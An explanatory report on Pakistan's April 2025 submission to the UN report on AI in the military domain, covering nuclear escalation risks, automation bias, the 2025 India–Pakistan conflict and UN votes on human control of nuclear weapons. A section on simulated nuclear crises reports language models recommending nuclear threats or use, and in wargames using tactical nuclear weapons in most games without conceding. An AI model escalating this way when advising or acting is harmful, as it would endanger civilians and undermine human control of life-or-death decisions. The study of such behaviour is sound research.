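# Pakistan's submission to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on AI in the military domain (A/80/78)

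## How the UN came to ask governments about military AI

In April 2025 Pakistan sent the United Nations a five-page statement of its views on artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces. The statement mainly argues that military AI can make war between nuclear-armed states more likely, by shortening the time for human decisions and by giving a government false confidence that it could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Pakistan wants states to negotiate "concrete measures" against this danger, but leaves open whether these would be treaty law or political commitments. It does ask for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war. Pakistan thinks all of this work belongs in the UN's existing disarmament bodies. The statement appears in an annex to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence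 in the military domain* (A/80/78).

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. Neither country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. The two countries have fought several wars, and India has the larger population, economy and conventional forces. Pakistan's planners therefore have reason to fear losing both a conventional war and the nuclear arsenal meant to deter one. The statement never mentions India, but it refers to "regions with tense nuclear dynamics", which presumably means South Asia.

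### Resolution 79/239

Until late 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted an international conference on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and South Korea hosted the next one in 2024. A separate group of states backed a Political Declaration on the same subject. The UN General Assembly had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI but did not take up military uses until its 2024 session, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

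The two conference hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, brought military AI to the UN in October 2024. They submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament. The General Assembly record of the draft lists 22 original sponsors and 43 that joined later, including Pakistan. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan sponsored it.

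The committee approved the draft on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239. The voting record shows 159 in favour, 2 against (Russia and North Korea) and 5 abstaining (Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia). Pakistan voted yes both times, as did India and China.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* shows that Russia, Iran and Israel asked for votes on the draft resolution, including on single paragraphs. The United Nations record of the committee stage lists each country's vote on all thirteen of those paragraphs. Pakistan supported every one. India voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph affirming that international law applies at all stages in the life of a military AI system. Argentina and Israel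 voted against asking the Secretary-General for a report, and Russia abstained on that request, but all three later submitted their views.

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* affirmed that existing law applies to military AI but set no limit on any weapon. It encouraged states to keep talking and to share knowledge with developing countries, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions. The Dutch representative told the First Committee that the resulting report would give states a foundation for more detailed work, according to *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a UN press release on the committee's vote.

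The Assembly asked for views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action, although states still dispute the exact definition. A group of government experts in Geneva had been working on them since 2017, and the Secretary-General had already gathered views on them in 2024. The Assembly wanted the new exercise to complement that work. States could still discuss autonomous weapons, and Pakistan's only explicit call for binding law concerns them.

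### The report and its replies

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) sent the request to all member and observer states on 12 February 2025 in a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter. The next day it wrote to civil society groups, scientists and companies, whose views the Assembly had also invited (UNODA, 2025). Pakistan's reply is dated 9 April, two days before the cut-off for the printed report, which is dated 5 June.

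The Secretary-General's own text fills barely a tenth of the report's 151 pages. It summarises what states see as the benefits and dangers of military AI, lists the rules and principles they have proposed, surveys existing initiatives and ends with the Secretary-General's conclusions. The rest of the report consists of the replies. The first annex contains those from 31 member states and the European Union, and the second contains those from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a dozen civil society groups, academic contributors, Microsoft and a few others.

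The summary rarely names the countries whose views it reports. It attributes them to "several States" or "some States", and readers have to check the annexes to find out which ones. Pakistan's influence is still visible in places. The passage on ethics, about AI leaving less scope for compassion, moral reasoning and human judgment, closely follows Pakistan's wording. The suggestion that the Conference on Disarmament take up AI and nuclear weapons also matches Pakistan's, though other governments may have made it too.

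In the report's conclusions, the UN Secretary-General urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. He also recommended that the General Assembly move towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

Thirty-one states replied in time, about one UN member in six. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compared that number with the 73 states that answered the 2024 request on autonomous weapons. They took the gap as a sign that governments have more capacity to address autonomous weapons than the rest of military AI, or at least more developed positions on them. That seems right, but the small sample is unusually good for nuclear questions because it includes seven of the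 nine nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The printed report has nothing from North Korea or the United States. The United States did send views under the resolution, and they are in the UN's online documents library, where the disarmament office also keeps submissions that missed the deadline.

A reply of this kind states a government's policy but is not legally binding. Pakistan could drop any of its proposals without breaking a legal commitment, and India is not obliged to respond to them. Publication did not make the reply UN policy either, since the Secretary-General presented the summary "without prejudice" to the positions of individual states. The five-page reply does give more detail than a vote for a resolution. It sets out what Pakistan would like to happen next, and other delegations can quote it back to Pakistan.

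### What Pakistan sent

The statement has 29 numbered paragraphs in two halves. The first half sets out five groups of risk. Strategic risks come first and get the most space, with four paragraphs on how AI interacts with nuclear weapons. Operational risks follow, under the subtitle "Loss of human agency". One paragraph then covers technical faults, such as corrupted training data and systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Three paragraphs deal with legal and ethical risks, and one with proliferation to more states and to armed groups.

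In the second half of its submission, Pakistan proposes work for four UN bodies. The Conference on Disarmament would take up the nuclear proposals, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would take up the ban on autonomous weapons. The Disarmament Commission and the First Committee would handle softer measures, such as guidelines and regular reports.

Two versions of Pakistan's submission are in circulation, Pakistan's own file and the edited text in the annex to A/80/78. UN editors removed the paragraph numbers, spelled out abbreviations and tidied the grammar. They also corrected the document number of a working paper containing a related proposal that Pakistan made to the Conference on Disarmament in 2023, changing CD/2397 to CD/2334.

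One of the smaller edits changes the scope of the proposed ban. Pakistan's file calls for a protocol "prohibiting LAWS operating without human control" or incapable of complying with the laws of war. In the UN version, the protocol would prohibit such systems "from operating without human control". The added "from" turns a ban on a kind of weapon into a ban on a way of using it, and the second half of the sentence no longer fits grammatically. Nothing suggests that anyone intended a change of policy. Pakistan's own file is the safer source for the exact scope of the ban.

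### The vocabulary of the argument

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. It is pre-emptive when the attacker acts because it believes the other side is about to strike. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Anything that makes one side's retaliatory weapons easier to find weakens its second-strike capability and so makes the relationship between the two sides less stable.

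Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. AI could be used in any part of this system, so "AI in NC3" can mean anything from a modest use, such as sorting radar data, to an alarming one, such as advising a head of government.

Conventional-nuclear entanglement is the overlap between non-nuclear and nuclear forces. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy who sees one moving cannot tell which kind it has, and an enemy who bombs its base during a conventional war may destroy nuclear weapons unintentionally. The side losing its missiles can then mistake the bombing for the start of a nuclear attack.

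A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends options to a human commander, for example by proposing targets, but does not fire weapons itself. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, so having a human make the final decision may offer less protection than it seems to.

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, come up often in debates on AI. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions in attack require commanders to take feasible care to spare civilians. All three call for judgments about a particular situation, which is why Pakistan doubts that a machine can make them.

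### Four bodies and how they decide

The UN has several forums for negotiating about weapons. The four that Pakistan names differ in who belongs, what outcomes they can produce and whether a single member can block a decision.

| Body | Members | What it can produce | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament (CD), Geneva | 65 states, including all nine with nuclear weapons | Treaty texts | Consensus |
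| UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC), New York | All UN members | Guidelines and recommendations | Consensus |
| First Committee of the General Assembly, New York | All UN members | Draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly | Vote, if any member asks for one |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Geneva | States that have joined the treaty | Protocols on particular weapons, binding on states that accept them | Consensus |

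The last of these is a treaty with its own meetings, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles its work on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues describe the group's task for 2024 to 2026 as drafting, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument" whose legal nature its members have deliberately left undecided.

Consensus means that no member formally objects, which in practice gives each member a veto. This has made agreement difficult. According to the UN record of a First Committee meeting in 2023, one speaker regretted that the Conference on Disarmament had not negotiated "for a while", although that is its mandate and it had met more than 60 times that year, with military AI among the topics. By then, the Disarmament Commission had gone nineteen years in a row without agreeing on recommendations on nuclear disarmament, according to UNODA's disarmament yearbook.

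The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 with 159 votes in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. Both states are members of the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions require consensus, so either could have blocked the resolution there alone. But General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so this one placed no new obligations on the two states that opposed it.

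## Why Pakistan says AI makes nuclear war more likely

Pakistan describes two ways AI could lead to nuclear war. AI in nuclear forces could mislead or displace the people who decide whether to launch. AI in conventional forces could start or speed up a war that comes to threaten one side's nuclear weapons. Pakistan makes this argument in twelve short paragraphs and gives no examples or evidence.

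### Warning systems and human judgement

Nuclear-armed states use satellites and radars to watch for incoming missiles, and the software that sorts the data can report an attack that is not happening. Pakistan warns that a simple malfunction, a cyberattack or data poisoning (an enemy planting false examples in an AI system's training data) could start a war this way. It adds that AI that works well in testing may fail in a more complicated setting. Nuclear crises are an extreme case because there have been so few. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a common concern that past crises provide too little data to train AI for the next one.

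They also cite the best-known false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and correctly treated the alarm as false. He was reasoning about American motives, which Oko could not assess.

Pakistan says that deterrence relies on "human rationality, perception, and political decision-making". Fear of retaliation can deter people, and people can also doubt an alarm. If software interprets the radar data, estimates the enemy's intentions and recommends a response, a human may still give the final order, but with less chance to notice a mistake.

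### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Most military AI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but Pakistan thinks it could make the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces more dangerous. For example, drones that find and attack mobile missile launchers without human approval might destroy some that carry nuclear warheads, even though nobody had decided to attack a nuclear force.

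Speed makes such mistakes harder to correct. Pakistan fears that war at "machine speed" would leave little time for diplomacy. AI has already shortened some military decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that the American military used a system called Maven in its war against Iran to give commanders targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. A government under that kind of attack has to respond faster too, but its diplomats have no comparable system to speed up their work.

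Pakistan also expects AI to make governments more willing to use force, because it seems to offer efficiency and a decisive advantage. In a crisis, automation bias could lead commanders to overlook their own doubts.

The legal, ethical and proliferation risks in the submission are less specific to nuclear war. For example, Pakistan fears that commanders might blame AI when something goes wrong, and that the spread of autonomous weapons could start new arms races.

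### False confidence in a first strike

Countries hide nuclear missiles on mobile launchers so that some would survive a first strike. AI can search satellite images, radio signals and drone footage for these launchers much faster than human analysts can. Pakistan warns that this could give a government "a false sense of confidence" that it could destroy all of an enemy's hidden missiles.

An invented example shows how much a modest error matters. A country has 50 mobile launchers. Its enemy believes that its AI will locate each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that it can destroy every launcher the AI locates. The true probability of locating each launcher is 0.80.

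| | What the attacker believes (0.95) | The truth (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of surviving launchers | 2.5 | 10 |
| Chance of destroying all 50 | About 8% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Chance that five or fewer survive | About 96% | About 5% |

The chance of destroying all 50 missiles is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 50th power, so it falls sharply when accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.80. Even on the attacker's own estimate, a perfect strike is unlikely, and two or three surviving missiles could destroy cities. Only a government that already expects to be attacked, or that trusts its missile defences to stop the survivors, should be tempted to strike. If it thinks its defences can stop five missiles, it will put its chance of escaping retaliation at 96%, when the true chance, at an accuracy of 0.80, is 5%.

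It is also generous to assume that the AI finds or misses each launcher independently, because one good decoy or camouflage net might fool the software every time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy has such a trick and the AI finds no launchers, and a 95% chance that it finds them all. The average is still 2.5 survivors, which gives a leader little idea of the 5% chance of facing all 50 missiles.

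The defender's fear can be dangerous even if the attacker never believes the optimistic number. The defender cannot inspect its enemy's software, and if it suspects an accuracy of 0.95, it must plan on having two or three launchers left after an attack. It might scatter its launchers early in a crisis, let local commanders fire them, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Su and colleagues expect that fears about second-strike capability could push states towards launching on warning, which would make a false alarm like the one Petrov faced far more dangerous. The enemy may also see launchers leaving their bases and think the defender is preparing to attack.

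Pakistani strategists had made this argument before. The Center for International Strategic Studies, an Islamabad think tank, held a conference in April 2024. The conference report, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, warns of "use it or lose it" pressure from AI in early warning and targeting. It also describes India's adoption of military AI, with American help, as a serious challenge to Pakistan's strategic balance.

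An AI that really did find 95% of the launchers would give Pakistan even more reason to worry than one that only seemed to. Pakistan's submission mentions only *false* confidence, which makes the problem sound like one that better software would solve.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Experiments give some support to Pakistan's claim about automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, though not in India or Pakistan. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The advice could be wrong. People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that this group changed their answers about 25% of the time, compared with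 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The trials counted include ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

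Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may be misleading because, judging by the total number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch.

Automation bias is real, but most people in the experiment resisted it, and the cadets resisted it better than the public did. Military training may explain the difference, although the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public. Neither group faced anything like a nuclear crisis. The test could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine raises no alarm, a failure that matters a great deal for early warning.

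Both overreliance on automated systems and distrust of them have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated Patriot air-defence system, and operators' habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the computer on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot the plane down.

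### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help write the assessments that reach a leader in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the roughly half that concerned escalation, the model advised a named nuclear-armed state and chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

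Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers, but chose threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31.1% of the time when advising North Korea and 19.9% when advising Pakistan, the second-highest rate. The rate was lowest for the United States, at about 10%, followed by Israel and India. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, if an Indian planner asked one of these models to play Pakistan, it would choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use about one time in five, whatever Pakistan's leaders intended.

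How much the answers varied is more worrying than their average. The answer was the same on all five attempts for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A leader who asked once could not know that a second attempt might produce the opposite advice.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more nuclear use when models played whole crises against each other. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose to make a concession, even when losing.

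Payne's games are also relevant to Pakistan's concern about time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. A deadline for the end of a game also differs from having minutes to judge a radar warning. The simulation came closer to Pakistan's fear of accidents. Its software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened when the software escalated a choice that was already extreme.

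The two studies' results probably differ largely because of their designs. Payne had models compete in a long contest, while the benchmark gave them single multiple-choice questions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and tested only in English. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. Both studies show that a model can look restrained in one test and reckless in another, but neither gives the probability that AI would cause a real nuclear war.

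### The case that AI makes war less likely

Several governments told the UN that AI could help prevent wars. The Secretary-General summarises their view that AI could reduce risks and help calm conflicts by improving awareness of a situation, and could help check whether states are keeping to arms control agreements. South Korea replies most directly to Pakistan's argument. It thinks AI can reduce miscalculation, misunderstanding and unintended escalation by analysing how other actors behave and detecting threats earlier. It also suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, could use AI to find unusual patterns in its data.

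Faster analysis could also give leaders *more* time. If software confirms in one minute what used to take five, a president has four extra minutes to think. Su and colleagues mention this possibility for the detection of attacks. It depends on whether armed forces give the president the minutes they save or use them to strike sooner.

South Korea offers no more evidence for its claims about miscalculation than Pakistan does. Its only practical example is a pilot project to make a UN peacekeeping camp in South Sudan safer and more efficient. It also accepts that overreliance on AI, and systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, could make miscalculation more likely. Nuclear crises are too rare to test either country's claims statistically, and states keep the details of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) secret.

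Pakistan and South Korea may both be right, because they are thinking about different uses of AI. AI that helps inspectors check declared nuclear material poses little threat to anyone's deterrent. But AI that improves a country's awareness of its enemy's missiles may reassure that country while frightening the enemy. Pakistan could see what South Korea calls better awareness as preparation for a counterforce strike.

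### A narrower claim than in 2023

In its 2023 working paper for the Conference on Disarmament, CD/2334, Pakistan called the threat from unregulated military AI "comparable to any category of WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction) and mentioned accidental launches. The 2025 submission includes neither point, although it still warns of accidents and "accidental escalation".

Pakistan has not explained the change, but the new argument is easier to defend. Comparing AI with nuclear or biological weapons invites the objection that most military AI sorts data, plans deliveries or predicts repairs. The 2025 version depends only on the claim that AI can make existing nuclear weapons more dangerous.

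### The May 2025 conflict

Less than two weeks after Pakistan sent its views to the UN in April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (Peri, 2025) dates the fighting that followed to 6–10 May. India calls its campaign Operation Sindoor and Pakistan calls the conflict Marka-e-Haq. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, neither side favors the other's name.

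Pakistan soon presented the conflict as evidence for its argument. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told the UN Security Council on 24 September that one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous munitions" and fast "dual-capable" cruise missiles against another for the first time. *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Pakistan's state news agency, APP, quotes him as saying this showed the dangers AI can pose. Asif also argued that AI lowers the threshold for using force by "making wars more politically and operationally feasible", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025).

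Pakistan repeated the example in the First Committee on 27 October 2025 (the statement misprints the year as 2024). This time it specified "autonomous loitering munitions", drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. It also asked how an AI-driven command system would react to the detection of a high-speed missile.

The missiles are weak evidence about AI because they blur the line between conventional and nuclear attack with or without it. Loitering munitions are more relevant, but they vary widely. *Silent Wings over Vermilion Skies* (Pradhan 2025), an issue brief published four days after the fighting ended, discusses the "possible use" of two types, the Harpy and the Nagastra-1. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that finds and attacks radars on its own, long predates the current generation of AI.

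Pakistan also used these weapons. Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, an article for an Indian think tank, describes drones as the main weapon of choice for both sides, but shares one of Pakistan's worries, that drones increase the risk of miscalculation.

India's own account is mostly about software that helped people make decisions. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said AI helped analyse intelligence and set priorities, and a weather tool helped with planning, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. The Jerusalem Post reports that India used more than 23 home-grown applications to give commanders a shared, live picture of the battlefield. One electronic-intelligence system was trained on 26 years of data on Pakistan.

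If that account is accurate, the software it describes fits Pakistan's April submission better than the weapons Pakistan highlighted. Software that learns the habits of Pakistan's forces over decades is close to the surveillance that Pakistan feared might encourage a counterforce strike. Pakistan did not mention the software in its October statement.

There is little independent evidence of how AI was used in the conflict. The most detailed claims come from the Indian army, which has an interest in presenting its technology as effective, while Pakistan has an interest in presenting it as dangerous. The army's claims do not show that AI selected targets without human approval, sped up either government's decisions or brought the two countries closer to nuclear war.

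## The rules Pakistan asks for and how other states answer

Pakistan wants governments to negotiate "concrete measures" on AI and nuclear weapons, and its submission suggests three as examples. States would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, stop using AI against each other's nuclear command systems, and limit AI that could encourage a first strike. The submission gives each one a single bullet point and does not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

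### Human control of nuclear weapons

Pakistan asks for a commitment to "maintaining human control and not replacing human judgment" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. This would clearly rule out a computer that could launch missiles by itself. The phrase about judgment may also rule out software whose recommendations a president has no time to question, but Pakistan does not say when advice replaces judgment.

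The commitment would also not address some dangers that come from human decisions. A government could let local commanders fire nuclear missiles in a crisis without breaking the commitment, because those commanders are human.

Inspectors would struggle to check whether states follow these rules, because a state would have to show them the system it most wants to hide and could change the software after they left. Governments could instead publish their rules for nuclear use, or tell each other how many people must approve an order and what software advises them. A government could lie, but its rivals would at least have a specific claim to compare with its exercises and their spies' reports.

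### AI attacks on command systems

Pakistan also suggests prohibiting the use of AI "to manipulate data or target NC3 systems". This would cover, for example, an AI-run cyberattack on the links that carry launch orders, or false data fed to an early-warning system. Pakistan presumably means data in nuclear command systems, but read literally, the phrase might forbid using AI to manipulate any data, which would include much ordinary electronic warfare. "Target" is also unclear, since it could mean hacking a radar station, bombing it or just locating it.

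The ban would cover only attacks that use AI. A state could still use human hackers to break into a nuclear command network, or bomb a command bunker that human analysts had found. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems by any means would address the danger more directly, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved.

Either version would be hard to apply because conventional and nuclear forces are entangled. Some radars and satellites serve both, so an air force trying to blind enemy air defences would need to know which ones to spare. States could exchange lists of protected sites, but an enemy could also use those lists to choose targets.

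The victim of a cyberattack might detect it without being able to trace it, and might keep quiet rather than admit a weakness in its command system. Some American and Chinese security experts also worry that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to judge the other government's role, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

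### AI that could encourage a first strike

The vaguest proposal is for "restraint measures" on the deployment and use of "certain AI-capabilities" that can "initiate pre-emptive strikes" and add to nuclear risks. Pakistan does not name these capabilities. Its main worry about first strikes is surveillance software that makes a government think it can find every hidden missile. A strict reading of the proposal would leave out this software, because "initiate" suggests a machine that starts an attack by itself.

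A broad reading would cover a large part of military intelligence. Software that can spot a nuclear missile launcher in a satellite photograph can also spot a conventional launcher or a fuel truck, and few armed forces would give it up. India would probably lose more than Pakistan because it has more satellites.

Nobody can count copies of a computer program, so any check would have to focus on equipment. For example, two neighbours could agree to keep surveillance drones away from each other's missile bases, and each could watch for violations on its own radar. The agreement would not prevent satellite imaging of the bases.

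Defence Minister Khawaja Asif returned to the idea at the Security Council in September 2025 and urged states to adopt measures against "pre-emptive incentives", Dawn reported. In Dawn's account, he did not name any capabilities either.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In autumn 2025, Mexico brought a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, close to the human-control proposal, to the First Committee. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

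In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding, but the Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

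This goes further than Pakistan's proposal by covering the whole command system, including sensors and communications, rather than only decisions about use. Unlike Pakistan's proposal, however, it does not ban AI attacks on command systems or limit the use of AI to find missiles.

Pakistan gave two reasons for abstaining, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a paper for the Singapore think tank RSIS. It said the resolution did not cover the full range of nuclear risks from AI and overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them.

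The complaint about missing risks fits the April submission well. The complaint about disclosure is more awkward for Pakistan, because published policies are one of the few ways to check a promise of human control. A state that will not publish its policy is asking others to trust its promise without that check.

Before voting on the whole draft on 31 October, the committee voted separately on two paragraphs. One warned that malfunctions, intrusions and biases in AI systems could lead to accidental nuclear use. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for this paragraph. Five of the others voted against it, and China, India and North Korea abstained.

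Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph containing that warning. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record, Switzerland thought the wording confused general digital risks with those specific to AI and might exaggerate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The same objection applies to Pakistan's submission, which warns that a malfunctioning early-warning system could start a war.

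Pakistan also abstained on the other paragraph, which put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. This is harder to explain, because another year of discussion would have been a chance to add any important risks the text left out. Pakistan may have wanted to keep the subject for the Conference on Disarmament, where it has a veto.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, according to RSIS. Egypt voted yes but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear powers had rejected the text anyway.

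### Is "human control" clear enough?

Russia argued most directly against an international commitment to human control. It told the First Committee that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment about them would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations. It wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). India also cited the lack of agreed concepts when it abstained, and added that AI might improve nuclear command systems.

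The wordings that governments have already used show that Russia has a point:

| Source | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| France and the United Kingdom | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| Pakistan's submission, April 2025 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons employment" |
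| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

Suppose an AI system filters which warnings reach a president, who then decides whether to launch. This seems compatible with the Chinese and American promise, but it seems to break the French and British one, which also covers the information behind the decision. If four nuclear powers can all say they support human control and still disagree about a case like this, they could sincerely accuse each other of cheating.

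But laws often work without exact definitions. The rule of proportionality, for example, gives commanders no formula for weighing civilian harm against military gain. States could also ban computers that launch missiles without a human order now, since these are clearly not under human control, and keep arguing about software that gives advice.

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear missiles seems right, but it might not change much, because no nuclear-armed state openly defends doing so. Most of what Pakistan fears involves a human who is nominally in charge but has too little time or trusts the software too much. A rule for that situation would have to set out what the human must know and do before giving an order. Switzerland similarly thought resolution 80/23 did not address the specifics of ensuring human control of nuclear weapons.

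### Does Pakistan's appeal cover Pakistan?

In April 2025, Pakistan wrote that it supports human control over the use of nuclear weapons and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that phrase means only the five recognised powers. Pakistan rejects the treaty as "inherently unequal and discriminatory", so it may not have had the treaty's definition in mind. But it does not clearly count itself among the nuclear-weapon states. In the First Committee in October 2025, India called itself "a responsible nuclear weapons state", while Pakistan spoke of its "nuclear capability", according to UN Transcripts.

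Supporting a principle is also weaker than promising to follow it. India came closer to a promise a few days later, when it told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Pakistan used stronger language at the Security Council in November 2026. Ambassador Syed Haider Shah said that decisions on nuclear use "must remain under human control" and that AI "must never be used to target" nuclear command systems, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). He made no exception for Pakistan, so the principle should apply to its own weapons, but in Geo News' account he did not describe how Pakistan's command system would follow it.

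Shah's reported remarks also omitted some of the 2025 proposals. They did not mention manipulating data, and they contained a general call for "measures of restraint and confidence-building" instead of limits on particular AI capabilities.

Outsiders know little about what Pakistan would have to give up under the rules it proposes. Its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, but Pakistan has disclosed little about the centre's military work or about any AI in its nuclear command system. Its submission lists ways armed forces use AI, from logistics to cyber warfare, without identifying which ones Pakistan uses.

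### The ban on autonomous weapons

Pakistan is much clearer about what legal form it wants for rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), even though the Assembly had asked governments to focus on other kinds of military AI. In its own file, Pakistan calls for a legally binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "prohibiting LAWS operating without human control or incapable of complying" with international humanitarian law.

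A weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already illegal to use. If it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, for example, using it among civilians breaks the rule of distinction. The half of the ban that covers such weapons would mostly restate existing law, although a protocol might help states agree on which weapons cannot comply.

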